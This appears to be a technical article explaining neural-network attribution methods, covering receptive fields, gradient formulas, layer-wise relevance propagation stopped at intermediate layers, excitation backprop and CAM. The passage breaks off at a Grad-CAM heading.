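# Explaining neural network decisions at intermediate layers: truncated relevance propagation compared with gradient-based methods

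## Networks, feature maps and attribution: the background

An attribution method takes one output of a trained neural network, such as an image classifier's score for "boat", and divides the credit for that output among the parts of the input. For images, the result is usually a heatmap over the picture, brightest on the pixels that contributed most. Researchers use these maps to check whether a classifier relies on the object itself or on something that often appears beside it.

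Many of these methods work backwards through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. Others stop partway, at a layer where the image has become a coarse grid of numbers, then score the grid's cells and stretch the result over the picture. The best-known example is Grad-CAM, which weights the grids of a late layer by averaged gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards from layer to layer, can continue to the pixels or stop early. The effect of stopping early depends on what the lower layers do to an image.

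### From pixels to class scores

A colour image enters a convolutional network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across these grids. At every location it multiplies each weight by the value underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map. Each layer has many kernels, so it produces many feature maps, which become the input channels of the next layer. Between convolutions the network applies a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

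The grids get smaller on the way up. The stride is the distance between two consecutive positions of the kernel, and a stride of 2 roughly halves the width of the output. Pooling layers also slide a window across each map, but they replace its contents with the maximum or the average. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the output width for an input of width $i$, a kernel of width $k$, a stride $s$ and a border of $p$ zeros on each side (the padding):

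$$o = \left\lfloor \frac{i + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

Without padding, a convolution loses cells at the border even at a stride of 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of ten layers of 5×5 kernels, which reduce a 240×240 image to 200×200. Most classifiers pad their convolutions to prevent this, so the grid shrinks only at layers with a stride greater than 1. The VGG networks, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), take 224×224 images and have five pooling layers with 2×2 windows and stride 2. These layers reduce the grid's width from 224 cells to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7.

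A small classifier follows the last grid. In VGG, it consists of three dense layers, in which every output depends on every input, and takes the 7×7 maps as its input. The later ResNet family uses a simpler classifier. According to the layer table in *Transfer Learning for Action Unit Recognition* (2018), a ResNet averages each of its final 7×7 maps to a single number and passes these numbers through one dense layer with 1,000 outputs, one per class.

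Each of those outputs is a class score, or logit, written $S_c$ for class $c$. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution methods usually start from the logit, since the probability of "boat" can rise just because the score of "car" has fallen. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, where they generated images that maximise a class score. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less recognisable.

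### How much of the image one cell depends on

The receptive field of a neuron (here, one cell of one feature map) is the region of the input that can affect its value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network of $L$ layers in a single chain:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{j=1}^{l-1} s_j$$

Each layer widens the receptive field by its kernel width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides below it. In VGG-16, a 3×3 convolution adds 2 pixels at the bottom of the network and 32 pixels after four poolings. At the final 7×7 grid, the receptive field is 212 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. In ResNet-50 it is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image. Neighbouring cells of the last grid have centres only 32 pixels apart in both networks, so in VGG-16 their receptive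 fields share 180 of their 212 columns.

The pixels in a receptive field don't all influence the neuron equally. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the neuron's output with respect to that pixel. Many paths through the layers can connect a central pixel to the neuron, but very few connect a pixel at the edge. In a one-dimensional stack of ten layers with kernels two cells wide and all weights equal to one, the outermost pixel has one path and the middle pixel has 252. The distribution of influence in stacks like this approaches a bell curve. Its width grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to that number. The derivation needs strong simplifications, such as linear layers or random weights, and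 Luo and colleagues also report that the effective field can grow during training. A cell of a trained network is probably most sensitive to the pixels beneath it, but its sensitivity to pixels further away has to be measured.

A 7×7 attribution must be upsampled before it can be drawn over the photograph. Upsampling enlarges a grid by interpolating between its values, so a map stretched to 224×224 fills 50,176 pixels but still contains only 49 independent numbers. The overlay also relies on the feature alignment assumption, that each activation mainly carries information from the image patch at the same relative position. The bell curve partly supports this assumption because influence is concentrated near the centre of the receptive field, but it can still fail because a receptive field of 483 pixels extends far beyond that patch.

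### Faithful, well localised, or finely resolved

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a function $F$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ as a vector $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The baseline is an input that represents the absence of evidence, such as a black image. The definition does not specify what counts as a contribution, so different methods can produce quite different maps for the same image.

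A comparison of two boat classifiers shows why it is hard to say which map is better. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that pools statistics of small image patches over the whole picture and applies a linear classifier to the result. On the boat class of PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 object classes, the two had similar average precision, 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector classifier. Their LRP maps differed more, with most of the relevance on the boat for the network and on the water underneath for the Fisher vector classifier.

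Suppose a different method produced a crisp map covering exactly the boat for the Fisher vector classifier. Most people would prefer it to the map on the water. It would have excellent localisation, meaning that the attribution falls on the object of the class in question, but poor faithfulness, because it would not reflect what the classifier used. The map on the water is faithful but poorly localised. For the neural network, which does use the boat, the same map can be both faithful and well localised.

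One concern is that the evidence for "it used the water" is itself an attribution map. Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do badly on boats out of the water, which is weaker evidence than a test. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) reported a test for horses, using the same two kinds of classifier, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They found that about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag in a corner, and LRP assigned the Fisher vector classifier's relevance to the tag. Removing the tag greatly weakened that classifier's "horse" decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's decision from "car" to "horse".

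Neural networks take such shortcuts too. In the same study, the network relied partly on the artificial padding at the image borders to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the style of padding strongly affected its output. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) averaged the predictions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, over pictures with the same background. When the background was railway tracks, CLIP tended to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" even if the object had nothing to do with trains.

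A localisation score can be used to assess either the classifier or the attribution map. Bach and colleagues divided the average relevance outside the object's bounding box by the average relevance inside it to measure how much context each classifier used. Someone who trusts the classifier to use the object could use the same ratio to grade the map. Sundararajan and colleagues object to grading maps by the share of attribution inside the box, and point to a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf also received attribution, possibly because it had helped the prediction. Judging maps by eye doesn't solve this problem. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, warn that people favour explanations close to their own expectations, and people normally expect to see the object highlighted.

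Resolution is how finely an attribution can separate neighbouring parts of the input, which is distinct from how faithful it is. A 7×7 map may be faithful about which of its 49 cells mattered, but it can't separate the hull from the waterline when both fall in the same cell. A map with a value for every pixel can separate them, but its values may be wrong.

### Three gradient formulas

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value:

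$$g_i = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan and colleagues plotted the absolute value of the gradient of the class score, taking the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. They argued that near the given image the score behaves like a linear function, with the gradient as its weights. The gradient therefore shows which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, which is a measure of sensitivity rather than contribution. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments that yield a final capital of $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The second returns far more per unit, but if someone put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 to the final capital and the second only 10,000.

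Multiplying by the input gives the contribution in this linear case, and the same recipe for a network is Gradient × Input:

$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a nonlinear network it can miss everything. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both formulas give $x$ no credit, although $x$ is the only input there is and has moved the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

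$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. The method needs 20 to 300 passes through the network instead of one, and its results depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if it is part of a black hull that raised the "boat" score.

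### Splitting the network at the stopping layer

None of these formulas requires $x$ to be an image. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, cut the network in two at the layer where the attribution ends:

$$f = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $f_{\text{pre}}$ is everything below the stopping layer and counts as mere preprocessing. The attribution method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$, whose input is the set of activations $a = f_{\text{pre}}(x)$. At a hidden layer, Gradient × Input becomes activation times gradient. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, write the resulting map as a sum over channels $k$ at each grid position $u$:

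$$M(u) = \sum_k a_k(u)\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(u)}$$

With full propagation, $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the identity and the method has to explain the whole network. Grad-CAM is usually applied with all the convolutional layers in $f_{\text{pre}}$. For a ResNet, that leaves only an average and one dense layer to explain. Both are linear, so apart from a constant, the logit is already a sum with one term for each of the 49 grid positions, and there is little left to explain. Rao and colleagues call explaining only the top of a network a significantly easier task. Comparing Grad-CAM at the last layer with integrated gradients at the pixels therefore largely compares two different tasks.

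Integrated gradients at the last grid satisfy completeness, so they add up to the full difference in the class score, because the whole score is computed from that grid. Such a map can account for $f_{\text{explain}}$ exactly and still credit the wrong part of the photograph, if a cell over the boat is activated by the water around it.

However, each extra layer an explanation passes through on the way down to the pixels adds a nonlinear function that can introduce errors. On Inception V3, a deep image classifier, Ancona and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods they tested often gave attributions the wrong sign and produced noisy heatmaps when run to the pixels. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features become less class-specific towards the input, so a layer with a finer grid may also reveal less about why the network chose "boat" over "car". What does an explanation gain and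 lose as its stopping layer moves up from the pixels?

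## How relevance propagation works and how it is stopped early

Layer-wise relevance propagation suits this question because it assigns scores to every layer it passes through, so a backward pass can end at any layer and still yield a complete attribution for that layer. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. The relevance in each layer should add up to the output score, and each neuron should pass on as much relevance as it received. Many formulas satisfy these constraints, at least approximately, and they can give quite different maps.

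### One step of the backward pass

LRP starts by setting the relevance of the chosen output to its logit $S_c$, and then moves down one layer at a time. Suppose the pass has reached neuron $j$, which holds relevance $R_j$. When the network classified the image, each input neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the connecting weight. Together with the bias $b_j$, a constant learned in training, the contributions add up to $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. LRP splits $R_j$ in proportion to the contributions. Neuron $i$ usually feeds several neurons above it, so its own relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them:

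$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

This basic rule is called LRP-0. The same step then repeats one layer down, with the new relevances $R_i$ in place of the $R_j$.

Layers without learned weights need little extra handling. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues send the relevance of a max-pooling cell to the input that had the largest value, and treat average pooling as a linear layer with equal weights. They merge batch normalisation, which rescales activations, into the neighbouring convolution before applying LRP.

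When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is small compared with the contributions, and LRP-0 produces very large relevances. If a neuron with relevance 1 has two inputs that contributed 100 and −99, then $z_j$ is 1 and LRP-0 gives the inputs relevances of 100 and −99. These still sum to 1, but each is about a hundred times larger in magnitude than the neuron's own relevance.

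### What the rules do with negative contributions

The epsilon rule (LRP-ε) limits this by adding a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, the two relevances above shrink to 50 and −49.5. Negative contributions keep their sign and shrink by the same factor as positive ones. If a neuron's input contributions mostly have the same sign, $z_j$ is large and the relevances hardly change.

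The gamma rule (LRP-γ) instead favours positive contributions. Samek and colleagues credit it to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a chapter that also covers how to choose a rule for each layer. Writing $w^+$ for $\max(0, w)$, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_h a_h\,(w_{hj} + \gamma w_{hj}^+)}\, R_j$$

where $h$ runs over all inputs of neuron $j$, and the bias counts as one more input with an activation of 1. Negative contributions still get negative relevance, but less of it as $\gamma$ grows.

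The z-plus rule drops them altogether:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^+}\, R_j$$

Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so a positive class score produces a map with no negative values. Such a map can't show evidence against the class.

The alpha-beta rule handles the two signs separately and lets the user set their weights:

$$R_i = \alpha \sum_j \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{P_j}\, R_j \;-\; \beta \sum_j \frac{\min(0, z_{ij})}{N_j}\, R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

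Here $P_j$ is the sum of all positive contributions to neuron $j$ and $N_j$ is the sum of all negative ones, with the bias counted as a contribution. (The 2015 paper used a plus sign and $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so its $\beta$ has the opposite sign.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, this is the z-plus rule, except that a positive bias also receives a share of the relevance. The gamma rule approaches the same setting as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the positive contributions together receive twice the neuron's relevance and the negative contributions together receive minus the neuron's relevance, however small they are.

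Samek and colleagues derive most of these rules from a first-order Taylor expansion at each neuron, which approximates the neuron's relevance by a linear function around a reference point. LRP-0 uses a reference point at zero, while the epsilon and gamma rules use points closer to the actual activations. This derivation works for the alpha-beta rule only when $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

### A dense layer with numbers

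The rules can give different results even for a layer with three inputs and two neurons. In this example, the inputs have activations 3, 2 and 1. Neuron A has weights 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of 1, so its contributions are 3, 2 and −2, and its activation is 4. Neuron B has weights 1, −1 and 3 and no bias, so its contributions are 3, −2 and 3, and its activation is also 4. The class score is three times A plus one and a half times B, so it is 18. LRP-0 therefore gives A a relevance of 12 and B a relevance of 6.

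One more step of LRP-0 multiplies each input's contribution to A by three, which gives the inputs relevances of 9, 6 and −6. The remaining 3 units of A's relevance go to its bias. The inputs also receive 4.5, −3 and 4.5 from B, so their totals are 13.5, 3 and −1.5. The table compares these totals with those from the other rules, using the same starting relevances of 12 for A and 6 for B.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Absorbed by bias and ε |
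|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 13.5 | 3.0 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 10.8 | 2.4 | −1.2 | 6.0 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| z-plus | 10.2 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 18.0 | 2.0 | −6.0 | 4.0 |

All five rules rank input 1 highest, but they differ on the sign of input 3. Setting input 3 to zero would raise the class score from 18 to 19.5, so it counts against the class by 1.5, exactly the amount LRP-0 gives. This match depends on the layer being simple. In deep networks, LRP-0 maps are noisy, which is why people use the other rules.

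### Conservation, and how little it guarantees

Each row of the table adds up to 18 only if the last column is included. Under the epsilon rule, a neuron with positive $z_j$ passes on

$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( 1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon} \right)$$

where $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ is the share that goes from neuron $j$ to input $i$. For neuron A this comes to 60% of its relevance, or 7.2 out of 12. With $\varepsilon = 0$ only the bias takes a share, and the figure is 75%. A negative bias has the opposite effect and injects relevance, so the inputs get more than the neuron had. A very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs everything. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls LRP's rules "semi-conservative", which seems the right word.

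Even exact conservation is a weak requirement, because it rules out some bad maps but doesn't show that relevance was assigned to the right inputs. Bach and colleagues gave a counterexample in 2015 in which each input gets a share of the score proportional to the absolute value of its contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, so nothing in the image can count against the class.

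### The cut-off point

Stopping LRP early takes no new theory, since the relevances of any layer are already an attribution for that layer. What needs deciding is how to get from there to the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, introduced the "mapping influence cut-off point" for this purpose. Above the cut-off, LRP runs as usual. Below it, the learned mapping no longer affects the propagation and only the receptive field counts. Each neuron spreads its relevance evenly over its inputs:

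$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_j}\, R_j$$

The sum runs over the neurons $j$ that receive input from neuron $i$, and $n_j$ is the number of inputs of neuron $j$. The formula is LRP-0 with every contribution $z_{ij}$ replaced by the same constant. In this sense, a cut-off replaces the lower layers with flat weights. The pixels in a neuron's receptive field get the same relevance whether they show the hull that activated the neuron or the sky next to it.

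The idea of stopping relevance propagation early came from older classifiers, where it was unavoidable. The Fisher vector classifier from the boat comparison describes image patches with SIFT descriptors, which are histograms of the directions in which brightness changes. A histogram doesn't record what each pixel contributed, so earlier LRP maps for this classifier spread each patch's relevance evenly over the patch. In the 2016 paper, Bach and colleagues made the stopping point adjustable. They stopped propagation early in the neural network to make its maps coarser, and carried it further in the Fisher vector classifier. A SIFT descriptor keeps separate histograms for a 4×4 arrangement of bins within the patch, so they could spread each bin's relevance over that bin's own pixels, which raised the resolution 16-fold.

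The cut-off can't be placed at just any layer. In a fully connected layer, every neuron has the same $n$ inputs, so each input gets the same relevance, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j R_j$. In the worked example, each input would get 6 for any weights that produced a class score of 18. The resulting heatmap is uniform and carries no information about the image. Convolutional layers avoid this problem because each neuron sees only a small window, so relevance that starts on the left of the grid stays roughly on the left. For VGG, this makes the last 7×7 grid the highest useful stopping layer. Bach and colleagues thought that another rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights, might still give satisfactory results in dense layers.

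Their experiment used PASCAL VOC 2007 and the two kinds of classifier from the boat comparison. The mean average precision over the 20 classes was 72.1% for the network and 60.0% for the Fisher vector classifier. They ran LRP with the alpha-beta rule on the network and with the epsilon rule ($\varepsilon = 100$) on the Fisher vector classifier. For each picture, they drew one heatmap with a cut-off and one without.

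The finer maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier mostly used the structure of the chair itself to recognize "chair", which was hard to see in the coarse map. In a picture of a dog in the snow, the same classifier reacted to black pebbles that looked like eyes, while the network reacted to an arrangement resembling a dog's face. The network also used context, for example by treating a chandelier in a living room as evidence for "chair". Bach and colleagues concluded that fine maps show local visual cues and coarse maps show where the classifier focuses. They suggested that a pathologist could use a coarse map to find malignant tissue on a large slide and a fine map to check what the classifier had reacted to there.

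These findings rest on visual inspection of the heatmaps. The paper does not test whether removing the highlighted regions lowers the class score, so it does not measure faithfulness, and the difference in "semantics" between coarse and fine maps is an interpretation. The cut-off for the network was also at the lowest possible step, right above the pixels, so the heatmaps are poor evidence about a cut-off at a 7×7 grid, where the flat weights would replace the entire convolutional part of the network.

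### From stopped relevance to a picture

At a convolutional stopping layer, LRP gives one relevance for each channel at each grid position. The usual first step is to add up the channels:

$$M(u) = \sum_k R_k(u)$$

Summing relevance over channels preserves the total but hides positive and negative contributions that cancel within a cell. If one channel at a position has a relevance of 5 and another has −5, the cell gets the same score as one where every channel has zero relevance. When propagation through a ResNet stops at the last grid, the LRP-0 sum matches the Grad-CAM map up to a constant, before Grad-CAM discards the negative values.

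Bilinear upsampling then enlarges the grid by interpolating between neighbouring cells, without regard to their receptive fields. It also doesn't conserve relevance, since going from 7×7 to 224×224 multiplies the total by 1,024. This is harmless for a heatmap but matters if the pixel values are read as shares of the logit.

Flat redistribution conserves the total relevance, but the term can refer to two procedures. One spreads a cell's relevance evenly over its whole receptive field in a single step. The other applies the flat formula layer by layer, which gives more to pixels near the centre because more paths lead to them. In the earlier stack of ten one-dimensional layers, the single step would give each of the 11 pixels about 9% of the relevance. Going layer by layer gives the middle pixel 252/1,024 of it, or about 25%, and each outermost pixel about 0.1%.

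In VGG-16, a single jump from the last grid spreads a cell's relevance over a square 212 pixels wide, almost the entire image, with a standard deviation of about 61 pixels in each direction. The standard deviation is about 28 pixels with the layer-by-layer version, if the pooling layers are flat as well, and about 13 with bilinear upsampling. Bilinear upsampling therefore gives the sharpest-looking map of the three, but that sharpness depends on the feature alignment assumption, which the procedure does not test.

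### Excitation backpropagation

A close relative of LRP was designed to stop early from the start. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, describe the backward pass as a random walk. The walk starts at the chosen output and moves down one layer at a time. From neuron $j$ it goes to input $i$ with probability

$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}^+}$$

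and the score of a neuron is the probability that the walk visits it. These are the same shares as in the z-plus rule. In the worked layer, the three inputs get probabilities of 0.57, 0.27 and 0.17, which are the z-plus relevances of 10.2, 4.8 and 3.0 divided by 18. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, accordingly describe excitation backpropagation as a rediscovery of the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$.

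The probabilities in each layer add up to the same total, as *Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (2017) points out, so a backward pass gives a usable map at whatever layer it stops. Zhang and colleagues stopped at an intermediate convolutional layer, added up the channels and enlarged the grid with bicubic interpolation, which is smoother than bilinear. They stopped early partly to avoid a full backward pass and partly because their formula requires non-negative activations, while pixel values can be negative once the average colour has been subtracted. After testing on held-out images, they chose the fourth pooling layer for VGG-16 and the second for GoogLeNet, another image classifier.

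They also used the pointing game to test how much the choice of layer matters. In this game, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls within 15 pixels of an object of the named class. In GoogLeNet, they compared layers whose grids were 56, 14 and 7 cells across on the shorter side. Their method was about as accurate at 14 cells as at 56 and only slightly less accurate at 7, a drop they attributed mainly to the low resolution. Maps of plain gradient magnitude became meaningless at 7 cells because they leave out the activations, which hold the information about position at that layer.

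Those figures are for a contrastive version of the method. The plain version often highlights every prominent object, so its map for "elephant" can highlight a zebra as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore computed a second signal for "not elephant" by negating the weights of the output neuron, and subtracted it from the first. On the harder images of PASCAL VOC 2007, this raised GoogLeNet's accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3% in the pointing game, which measures localisation rather than faithfulness.

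### The flat rule in later presets

Early LRP papers used one rule for the whole network. Later ones combined several rules and kept the cut-off point by using the "flat" rule in the lowest layers. The typical preset that Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe uses the epsilon rule in the dense layers, the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the input. Extending the flat rule to higher layers gradually turns this preset into truncated relevance propagation. The same group made three maps for VGG-16 on a picture of a cat and a dog, using the flat rule in the first layer only, in the first three convolutional layers and in all the convolutional layers. As the flat rule covered more layers, the maps went from showing local features to showing a very coarse blob over the animal.

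The same paper's LRP-CAM variant is the simplest form of truncation. It applies LRP-0 to the dense layers and the flat rule to every layer below them. Where LRP-CAM switches to the flat rule, class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM, would upsample the grid. LRP-CAM also keeps negative relevance.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured the share of positive relevance inside the object's bounding box, divided by the share of the image that the box covers. A uniform map scores 1. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs for training classifiers, adding the flat rule at the input raised the score from 1.80 to 1.90 when the layers above used $\alpha = 2$, but made no difference when they used $\alpha = 1$. On PASCAL VOC with a smaller network, the score rose from 2.48 to 2.72 with $\alpha = 2$ and fell slightly, from 2.66 to 2.60, with $\alpha =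 1$. The benefit of the flat rule therefore depends on the rule used above it. These scores measure localisation, and they cover only a flat first layer. The paper provides only pictures for the version with a flat convolutional stack, which resembles Grad-CAM.

Other researchers used the flat rule for more practical reasons. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (2017) compared networks whose lowest filters ranged from 2 to 11 pixels in width, which gives their heatmaps different grain. Spreading relevance evenly in some of the lower layers made the maps comparable. Samek and colleagues recommend the rule for highlighting receptive fields rather than the features inside them that contributed. A truncated map can fairly be described as showing the same thing.

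### Skip connections

The layers of a ResNet are grouped into blocks, and a skip connection adds each block's input to its output, so the layers don't form a single chain. When relevance reaches one of these additions, LRP has to split it between the block and the skip connection. Some skip connections also contain a linear layer, because the grid changes size at that point.

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, tried splitting the relevance in half and splitting it by size. If the shortcut delivers $h_s$ and the block delivers $h_m$, the split by size is

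$$R_s = \frac{|h_s|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R, \qquad R_m = \frac{|h_m|}{|h_s| + |h_m|}\, R$$

The two parts always add up to $R$. Otsuki and colleagues used the z-plus rule everywhere else, without biases in the denominator, so the method as a whole conserves relevance by construction. They confirmed this with ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures, where the total relevance at the pixels, at the input of the first block and at the input of the last block matched the network's predicted probability.

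However, the absolute values hide any difference in sign between the shortcut and the block. Suppose the shortcut delivers 3 and the block delivers −2, so the sum is 1, and this sum has a relevance of 1. LRP-0 would give the shortcut 3 and the block −2. The split by size gives them 0.6 and 0.4, which credits the block for an activation that it reduced. This is the same formula as the counterexample from 2015, applied to two inputs. Splitting by size may be a sensible compromise, since LRP-0 gives enormous values when the two inputs nearly cancel, but the fact that it conserves relevance is not a reason to choose it.

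Otsuki and colleagues tested each map by adding pixels to a blank image in order of attribution, then removing them from the full image in the same order, and recording the predicted probability. A good map makes the probability rise quickly as pixels are added and fall quickly as they are removed, so the score is the area under the first curve minus the area under the second. On ImageNet, the split by size scored 0.545 and the even split 0.517. Sending no relevance through the plain shortcuts gave 0.510 with either split. Rounding the finished map to eight levels, a final step unrelated to skip connections, had a much larger effect. Without it, a version that scored 0.510 dropped to 0.376, about the same as Grad-CAM's 0.371. Most of the lead over Grad-CAM therefore seems to come from the rounding.

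Skip connections also create a practical problem. Deep learning software stores only the activations it needs to compute gradients, and the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on the numbers added. The two values LRP needs for the split are therefore missing when the backward pass reaches the addition. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, apply the same absolute-value split to additions in any kind of network. Their software postpones the calculation, continues backward through the network until it can reconstruct the missing values, and then completes the calculation.

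Stopping propagation at the last grid of a ResNet avoids this problem because no shortcut lies above it. The problem returns if propagation stops even one block lower.

### What stopping early saves

VGG-16 needs about 15.5 billion multiplications and additions to classify an image, and its three dense layers account for only about 0.12 billion of them. LRP stopped at the last grid passes through only the dense layers, so it skips more than 99% of the backward computation. It also doesn't need the stored activations of the layers below. The network still has to classify the image first, which limits the overall reduction. In Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, propagating relevance through a convolutional layer takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward step through it, so classification with full propagation takes about three times as much computation as classification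 alone. Stopping at the last grid would cut that total by about two thirds.

Measured times can differ more than that. Otsuki and colleagues report that ResNet-50 takes 4.66 milliseconds to classify an image and 40.7 milliseconds to classify it and propagate relevance to the pixels.

In 2016, LRP could be too slow for a large experiment. The software ran only on CPUs and could take 30 seconds to produce one VGG-16 map. Zhang and colleagues needed about 116,000 maps for one of their datasets, which would have taken more than 950 hours, so they left LRP out of the VGG-16 comparison. According to Samek and colleagues, LRP on GPUs now produces hundreds of explanations per second. Saving time is therefore no longer much of a reason to stop early when explaining only a few images.

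## Grad-CAM and other gradient-based maps, and when they equal truncated relevance

Like truncated relevance propagation, Grad-CAM stops at a coarse grid, but it uses averaged gradients instead of propagation rules. At the last grid of a ResNet, Grad-CAM's map before the final ReLU matches the LRP-0 map, so a difference between "LRP" and "Grad-CAM" on such a network must come from something other than the choice between averaged gradients and propagation rules.

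### Class activation mapping

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean. Let $A_k(i,j)$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $w_k$ the weight from channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)$$

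The second form only swaps the order of the sums. Its inner sum is the CAM map:

$$M_{\text{CAM}}(i,j) = \sum_k w_k A_k(i,j)$$

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced this map and upsampled it to the size of the image. Apart from the factor $1/Z$, each value is one term of the class score, so CAM involves no approximation on the grid. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the step from the grid to the image "a huge leap of trust", though one that receptive fields partly justify.

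Many networks of the time ended in several dense layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild them. They replaced the dense layers, and in some networks a few convolutional layers, with one new convolutional layer, the pooling and a linear layer, then trained the result further on ImageNet. VGG's top-1 error, the share of images for which its first guess is wrong, rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of AlexNet, an older network, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and two extra convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. CAM therefore explains the rebuilt network, which may not use the same evidence as the original.

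The rebuilt GoogLeNet had a last grid of 14×14 cells instead of 7×7. It classified slightly worse than the original but localised objects better, with a top-5 localisation error of 43.0% compared with 49.3% for the original. This error is the share of images for which none of five guesses has both the right class and a good enough box. Zhou and colleagues credit the finer grid for the improvement. That seems plausible, but the new layer and the extra training also changed the network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the grid's effect.

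### Grad-CAM

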